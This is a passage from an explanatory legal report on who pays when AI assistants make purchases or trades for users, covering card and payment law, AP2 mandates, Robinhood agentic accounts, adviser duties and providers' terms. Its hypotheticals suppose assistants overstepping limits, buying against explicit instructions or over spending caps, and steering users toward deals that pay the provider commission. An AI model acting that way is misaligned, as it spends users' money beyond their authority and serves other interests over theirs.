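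It is also unclear whether customers can use the cover yet. American Express described it as a future service and promised full terms later. On 4 December, Apetrei (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* that cardholders would keep their cards' usual benefits and protections when paying through OpenAI's wallet, but did not mention cover for an assistant's errors. Customers should not count on this cover until American Express publishes the full terms and a list of registered assistants.

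### Approving each purchase in ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI avoids many disputes over whether a purchase was authorised by making the user approve each one. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced the wallet on 13 November, at first for US subscribers to its Pro plan. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves them with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then supplies a substitute card number, so neither the assistant nor the merchant receives the real one.

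The wallet belongs under "acts after approval" on the four-degree scale, because it doesn't yet let an assistant spend freely within a limit. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to eventually let users delegate purchases within a spending limit, a category or a period of time.

ChatGPT Wallet accepts only credit cards, according to *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's help pages. This helps users because it keeps them under Regulation Z and avoids the harsher exclusion in Regulation E. The merchant handles refunds, and the card issuer handles disputes. Chargeflow reports that, under OpenAI's terms, OpenAI does not decide or fund either one unless the law requires it. OpenAI may share its records of a purchase, which could help the merchant as easily as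 the user.

The user's approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details on the screen. If an important detail changes, the wallet has to ask for approval again. This protects a user whose assistant swaps one product for another after approval. It would help Maya less if the screen left out the one-hour connection, because she couldn't claim that the purchase was unauthorised. Whether she could still dispute it would depend on what the airline had promised.

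### What a signed mandate proves

The mandates that users and assistants sign under AP2, Google's payment standard, can settle disputes over what the user approved, which ordinary records often can't. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines telling an assistant to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The assistant buys one anyway. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the assistant provider's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment company's show a charge. All three are accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

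AP2 makes that connection. If a payment above the user's limit got past the wallet's checks, the mandate would be strong evidence that the assistant had exceeded its instructions. The conditions can also require a purchase to be refundable, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and that would have saved Maya most of her trouble.

A signature doesn't prove that the written conditions captured what the user meant. Luitel suggests that providers keep the original request alongside the structured version, so that an investigator can compare them. Even this comparison wouldn't help in Case A, because Maya never mentioned connections in either version. The airline would use her mandate as evidence that she got what she asked for.

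Under Regulation E, a user who gave someone access to her account is generally liable even for transfers that went beyond her permission. A mandate proving that the assistant broke its limits might therefore not get her a refund from the bank. It would be more useful in a dispute with the assistant's provider, because that dispute depends on whether the assistant did what she asked.

Luitel notes that AP2 doesn't specify how long each company must keep its records or how users can get them later. At least one other standard also leaves open who pays. EMVCo, the body behind many of the technical standards for card payments, published a draft framework in September 2026 that includes a shared store for records of what the customer approved. According to Chargeflow, the draft doesn't address disputes or liability.

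### Payments in the UK and the EU

In the EU and the UK, who pays depends mainly on whether the customer consented to the payment. The EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 both treat a payment as authorised only if the customer agreed to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form she had arranged with her bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, though the customer may have to bear the first €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK.

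This gives users a somewhat better argument than Regulation E does when an assistant exceeds its limits. A customer who agreed through her bank to payments of up to €100 has not obviously consented to one of €400. If she denies authorising a payment, the bank also has to prove that she did, and a record that someone used the right credentials isn't necessarily enough.

A customer's right to a refund can also depend on how she gave the assistant access to her account. Customers must take reasonable steps to keep their security details safe, and one who is grossly negligent can lose the entire refund. Typing a banking password into an unknown assistant might count as gross negligence. Under European law, a safer option is a licensed payment initiation service, which can start a payment from a customer's account with her consent. If the service is responsible for an unauthorised payment, the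 customer's bank refunds her and can then recover the money from the service. This protection does not cover a payment that the customer authorised and later regrets.

EU law also requires strong customer authentication for most online payments, which usually means two separate proofs of identity linked to the exact amount and payee. This requirement is hard to meet when an assistant picks the merchant days after its user has left. The rule has exceptions, including payments that a merchant takes under an earlier agreement. Visa (2026) announced in July that AI agents were already buying from participating merchants' websites in Europe on behalf of cardholders.

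Two other protections matter more when a purchase is bad rather than unauthorised. Under section 75 of the UK's Consumer Credit Act 1974, a credit card company is jointly liable with the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The customer still needs a valid claim against the seller. Consumers in the UK and the EU can also cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days without giving a reason. Someone whose assistant bought the wrong rucksack could send it back, although she might have to pay the postage. This right does not cover flights.

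Chargeflow reports that the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would make users choose whether to confirm every contract an assistant signs, only some of them, or none. A provider with a financial interest in a deal would have to disclose that interest and get the user's confirmation. The proposal isn't law, and it doesn't decide who bears the loss from a bad purchase.

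### Maya's flight, paid for in four ways

The table applies the US rules to Maya's $900 ticket. The last column assumes instead that the assistant bought a ticket for the wrong day, against her explicit instructions.

| Payment method | Ticket meets her conditions, but the connection is impossible | Ticket is for the wrong day |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Probably Maya. The airline pays if she shows that it didn't provide what it agreed to | Uncertain. Maya pays if the assistant had apparent authority, and otherwise the airline or the card issuer does |
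| Debit card | Probably Maya, with a smaller chance of a chargeback against the airline | Probably Maya, because she gave the assistant access |
| Wire | Maya | Maya, if the bank followed its security procedure |
| Stablecoin | Maya | Maya |

If Maya paid by credit card, she would struggle to show that the payment was unauthorised, because she told the assistant to buy a ticket and it bought one that met her conditions. The best reply is Goodwin's suggestion that any request for a ticket includes an unspoken condition that the passenger can use it. This is a sensible reading of ordinary English, but the airline could answer that it had no reason to doubt the assistant's authority.

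Her complaint against the airline may be stronger. If the airline sold both flights as one journey, it agreed to carry her home on that route, and she could argue that nobody can clear customs and recheck a bag in the time it allowed. The airline might respond that it would put her on a later flight if she missed her connection. If the assistant bought two separate tickets, she mostly loses this argument, because each airline is offering the flight it sold.

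With a debit card, she can't dispute the charge under Regulation Z and has to rely on the card network's chargeback rules. The $900 has also left her bank account, whereas a credit card customer can generally withhold a disputed amount while the issuer investigates.

Few airlines take wires, but a small travel agency might. Article 4A protects customers in some cases where an order names the wrong recipient, is for too much money or duplicates an earlier order, and the bank failed to use an agreed procedure for catching such mistakes. Maya's wire would have none of these errors, because the intended agency would receive the intended amount. She could get the money back only from the agency.

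FBT Gibbons describes x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an assistant pay a website without human involvement. The assistant pays in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The payment is final immediately, and neither the customer nor the merchant has a right to reverse it. The companies that issue stablecoins can often freeze them, but most do so only when a court or government authority asks. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, sets requirements for issuers' reserves but doesn't give customers a right to dispute a purchase.

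Maya might not know which of these methods the assistant had used. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that assistants looking for lower prices may send payments through newer systems with weaker protection. Merchants pay fees to accept cards, and those fees help fund chargebacks, so an airline could offer a discount for paying another way. An assistant told to find the cheapest ticket might save Maya $15 but give up her right to dispute the $885 she paid. PYMNTS found that 52% of consumers would want to choose the payment method themselves if an assistant made a $300 purchase for them. A user who delegates the purchase can keep some of the benefit of choosing by naming the card the assistant must use.

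## Who pays when an assistant invests badly?

The user nearly always bears the loss when an assistant invests badly, unless a registered adviser manages the account. Most of the trading assistants that brokers introduced in 2026 work inside self-directed accounts, where the broker treats every decision as the customer's own. An investment adviser must act loyally and carefully even if software picks the investments, and may have to compensate a client for careless management, though nobody compensates investors for an ordinary fall in the market.

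### Advisers and brokers

In US law, an investment adviser is someone in the business of giving paid advice about securities, such as shares and bonds. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes the adviser a fiduciary. In 2019, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates advisers and brokers, set out what this means. An adviser must learn enough about a client's finances and aims to give suitable advice, and must monitor the account for as long as the relationship requires. It must also disclose its conflicts of interest clearly enough for the client to give informed consent. A contract can limit the services an adviser provides but can't waive the fiduciary duty.

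A broker carries out trades. The SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires it to act in an ordinary customer's best interest only when it recommends a trade or a strategy to that customer. In a self-directed account, the broker usually avoids making recommendations, so the duty doesn't arise.

Henryk de Kwiatkowski, a wealthy investor, lost about $215 million in a few months of currency trading through the broker Bear Stearns. A jury awarded him $111.5 million because the firm had not adequately warned him of the risks. In 2002 a US appeals court overturned the award, ruling that because he had made his own trading decisions, the firm had no continuing duty to watch his account or warn him about it.

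Brokers are responsible for more when they have discretion, meaning the power to trade without asking the customer first. In *Leib v. Merrill Lynch* (1978), a federal court in Michigan explained that a broker with discretion must manage the account in line with the customer's needs and objectives, and keep the customer informed. Without discretion, the broker's duties mostly end once each trade is complete.

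Maya's assistant in Case B doesn't fit this scheme well. It chose every trade itself, as a manager with discretion would, but in an account whose rules were written for customers who choose their own trades.

Even in a self-directed account, a broker must carry out orders properly and is responsible for its own systems. In 2021 FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, ordered Robinhood to pay about $70 million, including about $12.6 million in restitution to customers. The failings included outages that left customers unable to trade and software that approved unsuitable customers for options trading. If Maya's assistant had tried to sell a falling investment and the broker's system had lost the order, she would have an ordinary complaint against the broker.

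### How agentic trading works on Robinhood

An outside assistant connects to a Robinhood agentic account through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems use other companies' services. A customer adds Robinhood's link in the assistant's settings, signs in to Robinhood, opens the account and moves money into it. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* lists Claude, ChatGPT and Grok among the assistants that can connect.

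A connected assistant can read the balances, holdings, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in the agentic one. It therefore has some of the information a careful adviser would ask for, such as whether Maya has other investments, but it has no legal duty to take that information into account.

Robinhood (2026) announced at the launch that assistants could at first trade only shares. Finder, a financial comparison site, reported in November that they could also trade cryptocurrency and options, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price and can expire worthless. They could not combine several options in one order, or trade futures. Even within these limits, an assistant told to "keep it safe" could lose a lot of money by putting the whole account into options that expire within days.

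The separate account limits how much money the assistant can reach. If Maya had moved in $2,000 instead of $20,000, the same 30% loss would have cost her $600. This is probably the most valuable protection for a cautious user, because the limit holds however badly the assistant trades.

Robinhood also sends an alert after every trade, shows profits and losses in its app, and lets the customer disconnect the assistant with one tap. Maya can see from an alert that the assistant has bought something, but not that the purchase is too risky for money she wants to keep safe. Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". It also makes customers responsible for reviewing their accounts, so ignoring repeated alerts would weaken any claim Maya brought.

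Robinhood Agents, which is built into the company's own app, requires approval of each trade by default. Finder found that Robinhood was still introducing approvals for outside assistants and that some customers didn't have them yet.

Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places the order. Robinhood says assistants will show customers a preview "when appropriate". If nobody has to approve the trade, the assistant may be the only one to read the warning.

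Approvals matter legally as well as practically. If Maya had left them on and a trade had gone through without her consent, the broker would have broken its promise, and she could complain that she never authorised the trade. If she had switched them off, the same trade would count as one she had allowed.

### "You assume all risk"

Robinhood's product page tells customers, "You assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", and its help pages say that "all investment decisions are yours". The company does offer to compare what a customer asked for with what the assistant did, and to help resolve disputes. The comparison could help Maya prove that she asked for safety, but Robinhood doesn't promise a refund if she does.

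These terms are reasonable for an outside assistant. Maya picked it, another company runs it, and Robinhood received an order from an account she had opened for this purpose. Robinhood is in a similar position to the airline in Case A, which couldn't see her instructions.

Robinhood's product page for Robinhood Agents still states that the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. That disclaimer makes less sense now that Robinhood is the provider as well as the platform, since it offers a choice of models, supplies the market data and handles the setup.

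*Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports the company's view that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that following one is like asking the internet or a friend. The comparison works if a customer asks an agent which funds are popular and then buys one herself, but not if the agent can spend $20,000 of her money from inside her broker's app.

The Advisers Act exempts a broker only if its advice is "solely incidental" to its brokerage business and it receives no special compensation for the advice. In 2019 the SEC took the position that unlimited discretion over a customer's account is more than incidental. Whether Robinhood must register as an adviser to offer its in-app agents may therefore depend on whose discretion the agents exercise.

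Robinhood can argue that the customer manages her own money, since she picks the model, writes the strategy, sets the limits and can insist on approving everything. This is convincing for an instruction such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock", one of Roberts's examples, because the customer has already made the investment decision. It is much less convincing when Maya says only "keep it safe", with approvals off, because something Robinhood set up then chooses the strategy. There is a reasonable argument that Robinhood is managing her money in that case, but no court has ruled on it.

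Payment complicates matters further. According to Roberts, Robinhood is offering one model free until the end of the year and charging for others by usage. A regulator would have to decide whether those charges are special compensation for advice or just the price of running software.

Robinhood has used similar disclaimers for its own software. Its *Cortex Agreement* covers an assistant that can carry out certain transactions, and includes a section headed "Not Investment Advice or a Recommendation". Such a heading helps show what the parties agreed, but regulators look at what a firm does as well as what it calls itself.

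A Massachusetts case is some evidence that the self-directed label has limits. In 2020 the state accused Robinhood of breaching a fiduciary rule for brokers by using app features to encourage frequent trading. Robinhood challenged the rule, but the state's highest court upheld it in 2023, and the company agreed the next year to pay $7.5 million to settle this and a separate matter. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the app had given advice.

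Robinhood also has a financial interest in how often assistants trade. The Information explains that the company charges no commission on shares, but trading firms pay it for sending them customers' orders. More orders generally mean more revenue, whether or not the customer gains. By November, according to Finder, agentic accounts had produced more than $1.6 billion of trades, about six times the money Robinhood had reported in them. This doesn't prove that assistants trade too much, because options can inflate the total and active traders probably signed up first. But an adviser paid this way would need its client's informed consent, and would break its duty of loyalty if it traded more to earn more.

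### Webull, Public, SoFi and Coinbase

Webull, like Robinhood, lets customers use an outside assistant. Finder reports that Webull's version is open to all its US clients and also covers futures and event contracts, which pay out according to whether something happens. A customer trading futures can lose more than she deposited, so a separate account would not necessarily cap her loss.

SoFi keeps AI inside its own app. Finder recommends its Composer tool to cautious investors because it carries out predefined strategies that the customer has already reviewed. This makes unpleasant surprises less likely, but it also makes it harder for the customer to blame anyone else for the strategy.

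Finder puts Public in the same group as SoFi, while Roberts reports that customers of Public, Coinbase and eToro can connect outside assistants. Public may well both supply its own assistant and accept orders from outside ones. The difference matters to a user with a complaint, because a broker that supplies the assistant bears more responsibility than one that only accepts an assistant's orders. Finder earns money when readers open accounts with some of the firms it covers, so its recommendations deserve more caution than its descriptions.

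### Automated advisers

Automated advice predates these products. Since about 2010, "robo-advisers" have asked customers about their age, goals and tolerance for losses, then invested their money in a mix of funds and rebalanced it automatically. These services usually register with the SEC as investment advisers.

Robinhood's automated investing service, Robinhood Strategies, belongs to a subsidiary that is a registered adviser. A customer could put $10,000 into Strategies and $10,000 into an agentic account in the same app. Software would help run both, but Robinhood would owe her a fiduciary duty only for the money in Strategies.

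Coinbase also does both, accepting outside assistants and offering an AI advice service, Coinbase Advisor, under an investment adviser's registration. Registration requires the adviser to publish its fees, conflicts and disciplinary history, appoint a compliance officer, and keep records that SEC examiners can inspect, but it doesn't mean that the SEC has approved the advice. The fiduciary duty also applies.

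SEC staff explained in 2017 how these obligations apply when there is no human adviser. A robo-adviser's questionnaire should collect enough information to support the advice it leads to, and the firm should deal with contradictory answers. If Maya said she wanted safety but ticked a box for the highest possible return, the software should detect the conflict. The staff also expected firms to test their algorithms and monitor how they performed.

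An adviser's fiduciary duty under the Advisers Act gives clients limited remedies in court. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that clients can use the Act to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover their fees, but not to claim damages for investment losses. Maya would have to sue for those under state law, for example for negligence or breach of fiduciary duty, and her contract might require her to arbitrate instead.

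The SEC can act without her. In several cases it has made automated advisers pay for failures in their own products:

- Wealthfront told clients that it would watch for trades that could undo the benefit of its tax-saving strategy. Such trades occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in the strategy. It paid a $250,000 penalty in 2018.
- Schwab's robo-adviser held part of each portfolio in cash, which an affiliated bank lent out at a profit. Schwab told clients that a disciplined investment method determined the amount, although its own analysis showed that the cash would make them worse off in most market conditions. It paid $187 million in 2022.
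- Betterment checked accounts for tax savings less often than it had told clients, and coding errors stopped it from making some savings at all. More than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in possible tax benefits, and the company paid $9 million in 2023.

A 2011 case comes closer to bad investing. AXA Rosenberg, which managed money mainly for institutions, found a coding error that had disabled part of the risk controls in its investment model. Senior staff hid the mistake and delayed fixing it. The firm paid $217 million to compensate clients and a $25 million penalty.

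The firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The cases are good evidence that an adviser can't avoid responsibility by blaming its program, because the SEC treated each failure as the firm's. They are weaker evidence that a client can recover money lost to a poor investment decision, because the SEC punished misleading statements and concealment. It would be harder to hold a firm liable if it had tested its AI adviser well and described it honestly, but the AI still invested badly.

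### Why SIPC does not cover bad trades

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which Congress created in 1970, protects customers whose broker fails. If shares or cash are missing from their accounts, SIPC works to restore them, up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 for cash. It does not cover losses from bad investments, though a user could easily think it does, because many brokers advertise that they are members.

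When a broker fails, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) restores what should be in the customer's account, whatever that is now worth. Suppose Maya's assistant made trades that lost $6,000 and left her with shares worth about $14,000. If her broker then collapsed and the shares were missing, SIPC would try to return them or their value, but not the $6,000.

Covering bad trades would cost SIPC much more than its current protection does, because customers could take wild risks, keep the gains and leave SIPC with the losses. Assistants can now trade cryptocurrency too, but SIPC does not cover cryptocurrency held through Robinhood's crypto business.

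### What US regulators have said

On 23 June 2026, a group of House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about agentic trading. Several of the letter's 13 questions concern who should pay (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026). The lawmakers asked whether a broker's duties shrink when a customer connects an outside assistant, and when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether the assistant, or whoever controls it, must act in the user's best interest.

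They pointed out that a model may not understand an investor's risk tolerance, how long she plans to invest, or when she will need the money. Maya didn't tell her assistant any of these things, and a registered adviser would have had to ask about them.

Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) notes that the lawmakers also asked whether Congress needs to change the law. They wanted written answers by 31 July. Finder's November review mentions the deadline but doesn't mention a reply, and it describes the regulatory framework as still being written.

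The lawmakers urged the SEC to revive a 2023 proposal that it had withdrawn in June 2025. The proposal would have made brokers and advisers eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest in the technology they use with investors. It could have helped against an assistant that steers users towards trades that profit its broker, but it would have done little about one that makes bad investments without any conflict of interest.

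Atkins seems unlikely to propose a large new set of rules, since FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets* reports that he rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regime. He did say that the SEC might write rules on how the definition of a broker-dealer applies to software-based trading interfaces. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), he praised the SEC for letting electronic trading systems in the 1990s operate under brokers' rules instead of the heavier ones for stock exchanges. A similar approach to trading assistants might bring them under supervision without making anyone a fiduciary.

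Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026) quotes Atkins as saying that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium". That principle helps a user whose provider lied about its product or rigged the assistant's choices. Case B may involve no such misconduct, only poor choices by the software.

Another SEC official, Brian Daly, directs the division that oversees advisers. According to Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue*, his list of questions regulators may face included whether a model would require registration as an investment adviser and how the agency would supervise it. By October he was telling advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, as The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reports. Registered firms can follow that advice because they already know their duties, but a company that doesn't know whether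 it is an adviser is in a more awkward position, as are its users.

FINRA has concentrated on supervision. According to Finder, FINRA's 2026 oversight report named AI agents that act without human validation as an emerging risk for brokers to manage. This gives brokers a reason to control the AI they use themselves, but it doesn't settle what they owe a customer who uses her own AI assistant.

### The UK and the EU

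In the UK, a business that manages someone else's investments at its own discretion needs permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), even if it uses AI to make the decisions. The FCA has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI rather than write separate ones.

The most relevant existing rule is the Consumer Duty, which since 2023 has required firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. A British broker that let customers connect assistants could struggle to argue that an assistant misreading "keep it safe" was unforeseeable. But the Duty doesn't guarantee investment returns, and a customer who knowingly accepts a risk still bears it.

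British users can't sue a firm just for breaching the Consumer Duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. If an authorised adviser has gone out of business, the UK's compensation scheme can pay up to £85,000 for losses caused by its bad advice, which SIPC doesn't cover. Neither the ombudsman nor the scheme is likely to help against a foreign AI provider that the FCA has never authorised.

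EU rules require firms that manage portfolios to check that investments suit the client. In 2024 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, warned that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. As in the United States, the rules protect clients of investment firms much better than they protect people who connect a general-purpose assistant to an account they run themselves.

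### How much of Maya's $6,000 could she recover?

Maya's account fell from $20,000 to $14,000. Suppose a portfolio that suited her instruction would have fallen 5% over the same period, to $19,000. The mismanagement then cost her the $5,000 difference. US arbitrators often use this kind of comparison, known as the well-managed portfolio measure.

The choice of comparison can matter as much as the argument about fault. Maya could say that "keep it safe" meant leaving the money in cash, so she would still have $20,000 and could claim the full $6,000. Her opponent might instead propose an ordinary mix of shares and bonds, which would have fallen 12% to $17,600 and would cut the claim to $3,600. Her instruction supports both readings to some degree. An adviser would have written down her goals at the start, and that record would narrow the dispute.

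The table applies if $5,000 is the right figure, and it covers only the firm that holds or manages the account. It does not cover any claim against a separate company behind the assistant.

| Arrangement | Could she recover the $5,000? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assistant in a self-directed account | Probably not | The broker carried out the orders it received and recommended nothing |
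| Broker's own in-app assistant | Uncertain | Whether the assistant's choices count as the broker's advice or management |
| Automated strategy that she reviewed and switched on | Probably not | She chose the strategy, unless the broker recommended it or misdescribed it |
| Registered automated adviser | Possibly | Whether the portfolio suited the goals and limits she gave |
| Human broker with discretion | Possibly | Whether the trades suited her needs and objectives |

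With a registered adviser, Maya would need to show more than a loss. Her case would be fairly good if she had told the adviser that she couldn't afford to lose much and it had still bought risky shares, but poor if she had described herself as an adventurous investor on the questionnaire.

Whether Maya had approvals turned on would affect her claim against a broker that supplies its own assistant. If they were off, she would argue that the broker had managed her money. If they were on, she would have to argue that each proposal was a recommendation and that the broker had failed to act in her best interest when making it. Her approval would then matter less than the quality of the proposals. Both arguments are plausible, but Maya would have to pay to test them.

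That may not be worthwhile for $5,000. Brokers' contracts usually send disputes to FINRA arbitration, which has a simplified procedure for claims of up to $50,000, normally with one arbitrator and no hearing. Maya would still need to explain what a suitable portfolio looked like and why the assistant's trades fell short of it, and an expert witness could cost more than she hopes to win.

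## Can the user recover from the company behind the assistant?

A user can sue the company behind her assistant, but under US law she will probably recover little or none of the money the assistant lost. Contract law lets people recover lost money, but providers' terms exclude most of that compensation. Negligence and product liability law rarely help someone who has lost only money. Users in the UK and the EU have a better chance because courts there can strike out unfair terms. Users anywhere have a better claim if the provider misled them.

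### What users agree to

OpenAI updated its *Service terms* (2026) on 13 November, the day it announced ChatGPT Wallet. The terms make users responsible for whatever OpenAI's agentic features do on their behalf, including purchases. Users must set suitable limits, review what the assistant does, monitor their accounts and "promptly raise any errors with the relevant financial institution or payment provider". Maya would therefore have to go back to her bank, which will usually treat the payment as authorised.

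The US version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes the user responsible for "all Actions" the assistant takes. The user also accepts that these may not "operate as you intended" and that she shouldn't rely on them without checking them independently. Checking first is sensible advice for an answer, but it is harder to follow for a non-refundable ticket, because Maya has already paid $900 by the time she can check it.

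Anthropic rewrote these clauses as its assistant became able to take actions. The European version of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) covered the prompts users submitted but didn't mention actions. By October 2025, the company had added responsibility for actions and a ban on relying on its services to buy or sell securities.

The ban could hurt Maya in Case B because Anthropic could argue that she lost the money through a use it had forbidden. A Robinhood customer who connects Claude and lets it pick her shares appears to break Anthropic's consumer terms, unless separate terms allow it. OpenAI describes its financial features as "for informational purposes only" and leaves users responsible for the decisions they make using those features.

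The table compares the main limits in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and two versions of Anthropic's terms. The second row assumes a subscription of 20 dollars or pounds a month.

| | OpenAI, US | Anthropic, US | Anthropic, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on what the company pays | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or £100, whichever is greater, with exceptions |
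| Cap for this subscriber | $240 | $120 | £120 |
| Promises about quality | None ("as is") | None ("as is") | None beyond the user's statutory rights |
| Where the user can bring a claim | Arbitration or small claims court | Courts in San Francisco | Courts in the UK |

Maya might not even receive the capped amount. Anthropic excludes liability for all damages, including direct and foreseeable ones, so the $120 matters only if a court refuses to enforce that exclusion. OpenAI excludes "consequential" damages, which compensate for the knock-on effects of a failure. A court could decide that a bad booking directly cost Maya only part of a $20 subscription, and that the wasted $900 was a knock-on effect.

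OpenAI's users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. If they don't, they also give up class actions, in which many customers sue together. Class actions matter most for losses that few people would hire a lawyer to recover, such as the $40 a month in Case C. If an assistant accepted pointless insurance for 100,000 OpenAI customers, each would have to claim individually, although the arbitrators would handle similar claims in batches of up to 50. Anthropic's US terms contain no arbitration clause or class-action waiver.

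Small claims court may be the most practical route for one person. OpenAI's terms allow it, and California's limit for individuals is $12,500, which is more than Maya lost in any of her three cases.

Anthropic's US users also agree to cover the company's costs if someone makes a claim against it because of how they used the service. If a merchant sued Anthropic over orders that Maya's assistant had placed, the company could try to make her pay those costs. OpenAI asks this only of businesses.

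### Breach of contract

To win a contract claim, Maya must prove that the provider made a promise and broke it, and that the breach caused her a foreseeable loss. The promise is hard to prove because neither company promises that its assistant will choose well. In Case A the assistant also kept to every condition she gave it.

The user would have a stronger claim based on a specific promise about how the product works. If a provider promised on its settings page that the assistant would never spend more than $100 without approval, and it spent $900, she could point to a broken promise. The provider might reply that its terms are the "entire agreement" and that the settings page isn't part of them. That argument would be unattractive for a control the provider itself built, but it could more easily exclude advertisements.

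Goodwin notes that card-network rules don't stop users from suing a provider for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority they gave it. It expects the outcome to depend on what the user said, how the assistant interpreted it and what records exist. The provider will hold most of those records.

A cap on liability may hold even when the breach is clear. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company used a program to prepare a bid and bid about $1.95 million less than it intended. The software maker already knew about the bug, but Washington's Supreme Court still enforced a licence term limiting the maker's liability to the price of the software.

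A consumer can argue more convincingly than a construction company that a liability cap is too one-sided to enforce. But providers can reasonably respond that a company charging $20 a month can't also insure a $20,000 portfolio at that price.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's US terms both use California law, which doesn't let a company limit its liability for fraud or deliberate injury. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that this rule applies to caps on damages as well as complete exclusions. In that case, a barbecue sauce company accused its manufacturer of trying to take over its business with a copy of the sauce. The court added that the rule doesn't apply to claims only for breach of contract. Maya could argue that the cap doesn't apply if a provider secretly steered her towards an insurer that paid it commission, but the cap probably does apply if the assistant just made a poor choice.

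### Which terms UK and EU courts might strike out

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives paying customers some rights that a company can't remove by contract. A company must perform services with reasonable care and skill, and any software it sells must be of satisfactory quality and fit for purpose. Other terms don't bind a consumer if they are unfair, meaning they create a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment, contrary to good faith.

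Anthropic has adapted its UK terms accordingly. It accepts responsibility for foreseeable losses from its own negligence or breach of contract, up to the cap. It also states that nothing in the terms limits a subscriber's right to services that are of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. A UK subscriber could therefore argue that the cap doesn't apply if the assistant was unfit to book travel. Someone on the free version couldn't rely on that wording.

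The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 has a similar fairness test. A court that finds a term unfair must ignore it and generally can't substitute a milder version, so a company that sets its liability cap too low risks having no cap. The current European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also preserves the right to services of satisfactory quality, but still makes users responsible for all the assistant's actions.

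That clause looks vulnerable if a provider uses it to charge a consumer for the provider's own mistakes, such as a purchase over her spending limit. The caps also look vulnerable because they could leave someone who lost thousands with about £100. A clause requiring users to give clear instructions would probably survive. So would the ban on securities trading, if the company makes it prominent, because it describes what the service is for.

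Even if a court strikes out a term capping the provider's liability, the user must still show that the provider did something wrong, and the standard remedies may not suit her. Coyle's *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* points out that the Consumer Rights Act mainly offers repair, repeat performance or a price reduction, which are often inadequate for expensive or irreversible transactions. Booking the flight again won't refund the first ticket, and a reduction in the price of a £20 subscription can't exceed £20. British courts can also award damages for the loss itself, and removing the cap would help her recover those.

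### Negligence and pure economic loss

To win a negligence claim, Maya would have to prove that the provider owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her loss. She wouldn't have to prove that it broke a promise.

The user might be able to prove that the company was careless. Goodwin advises providers to require approval for unusual purchases and to warn users about unfavourable merchant terms before the assistant buys anything. A provider that let its assistant buy non-refundable tickets with neither safeguard would have a weak defence.

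The larger obstacle is that Maya lost only money. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, a financial loss that doesn't result from injury to a person or damage to property. If a faulty assistant had overheated her laptop and burned her desk, she could claim for the desk. But her wasted fare, the fall in her investments and the unwanted insurance premiums are all pure economic losses, and US courts often refuse to award compensation for these in negligence claims.

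One reason for the rule is that a single mistake can cost a huge number of people money. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of households from their homes, local businesses sued over lost customers. California's Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims in 2019 because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage.

Another reason is that people with a contract can decide in advance who will bear a financial loss. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), a borrower lost his home and accused the bank of carelessly handling his requests to change the terms of his loans. The same court ruled that he couldn't sue for negligence, because the claim arose from his contract with the bank. Maya would face the same objection, since she also has a contract with the provider.

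This reasoning is less persuasive for an ordinary user, who clicked "agree" without negotiating anything. Judges who follow it tell her to use her contract to recover lost money, but the provider has used that contract to exclude liability for such losses.

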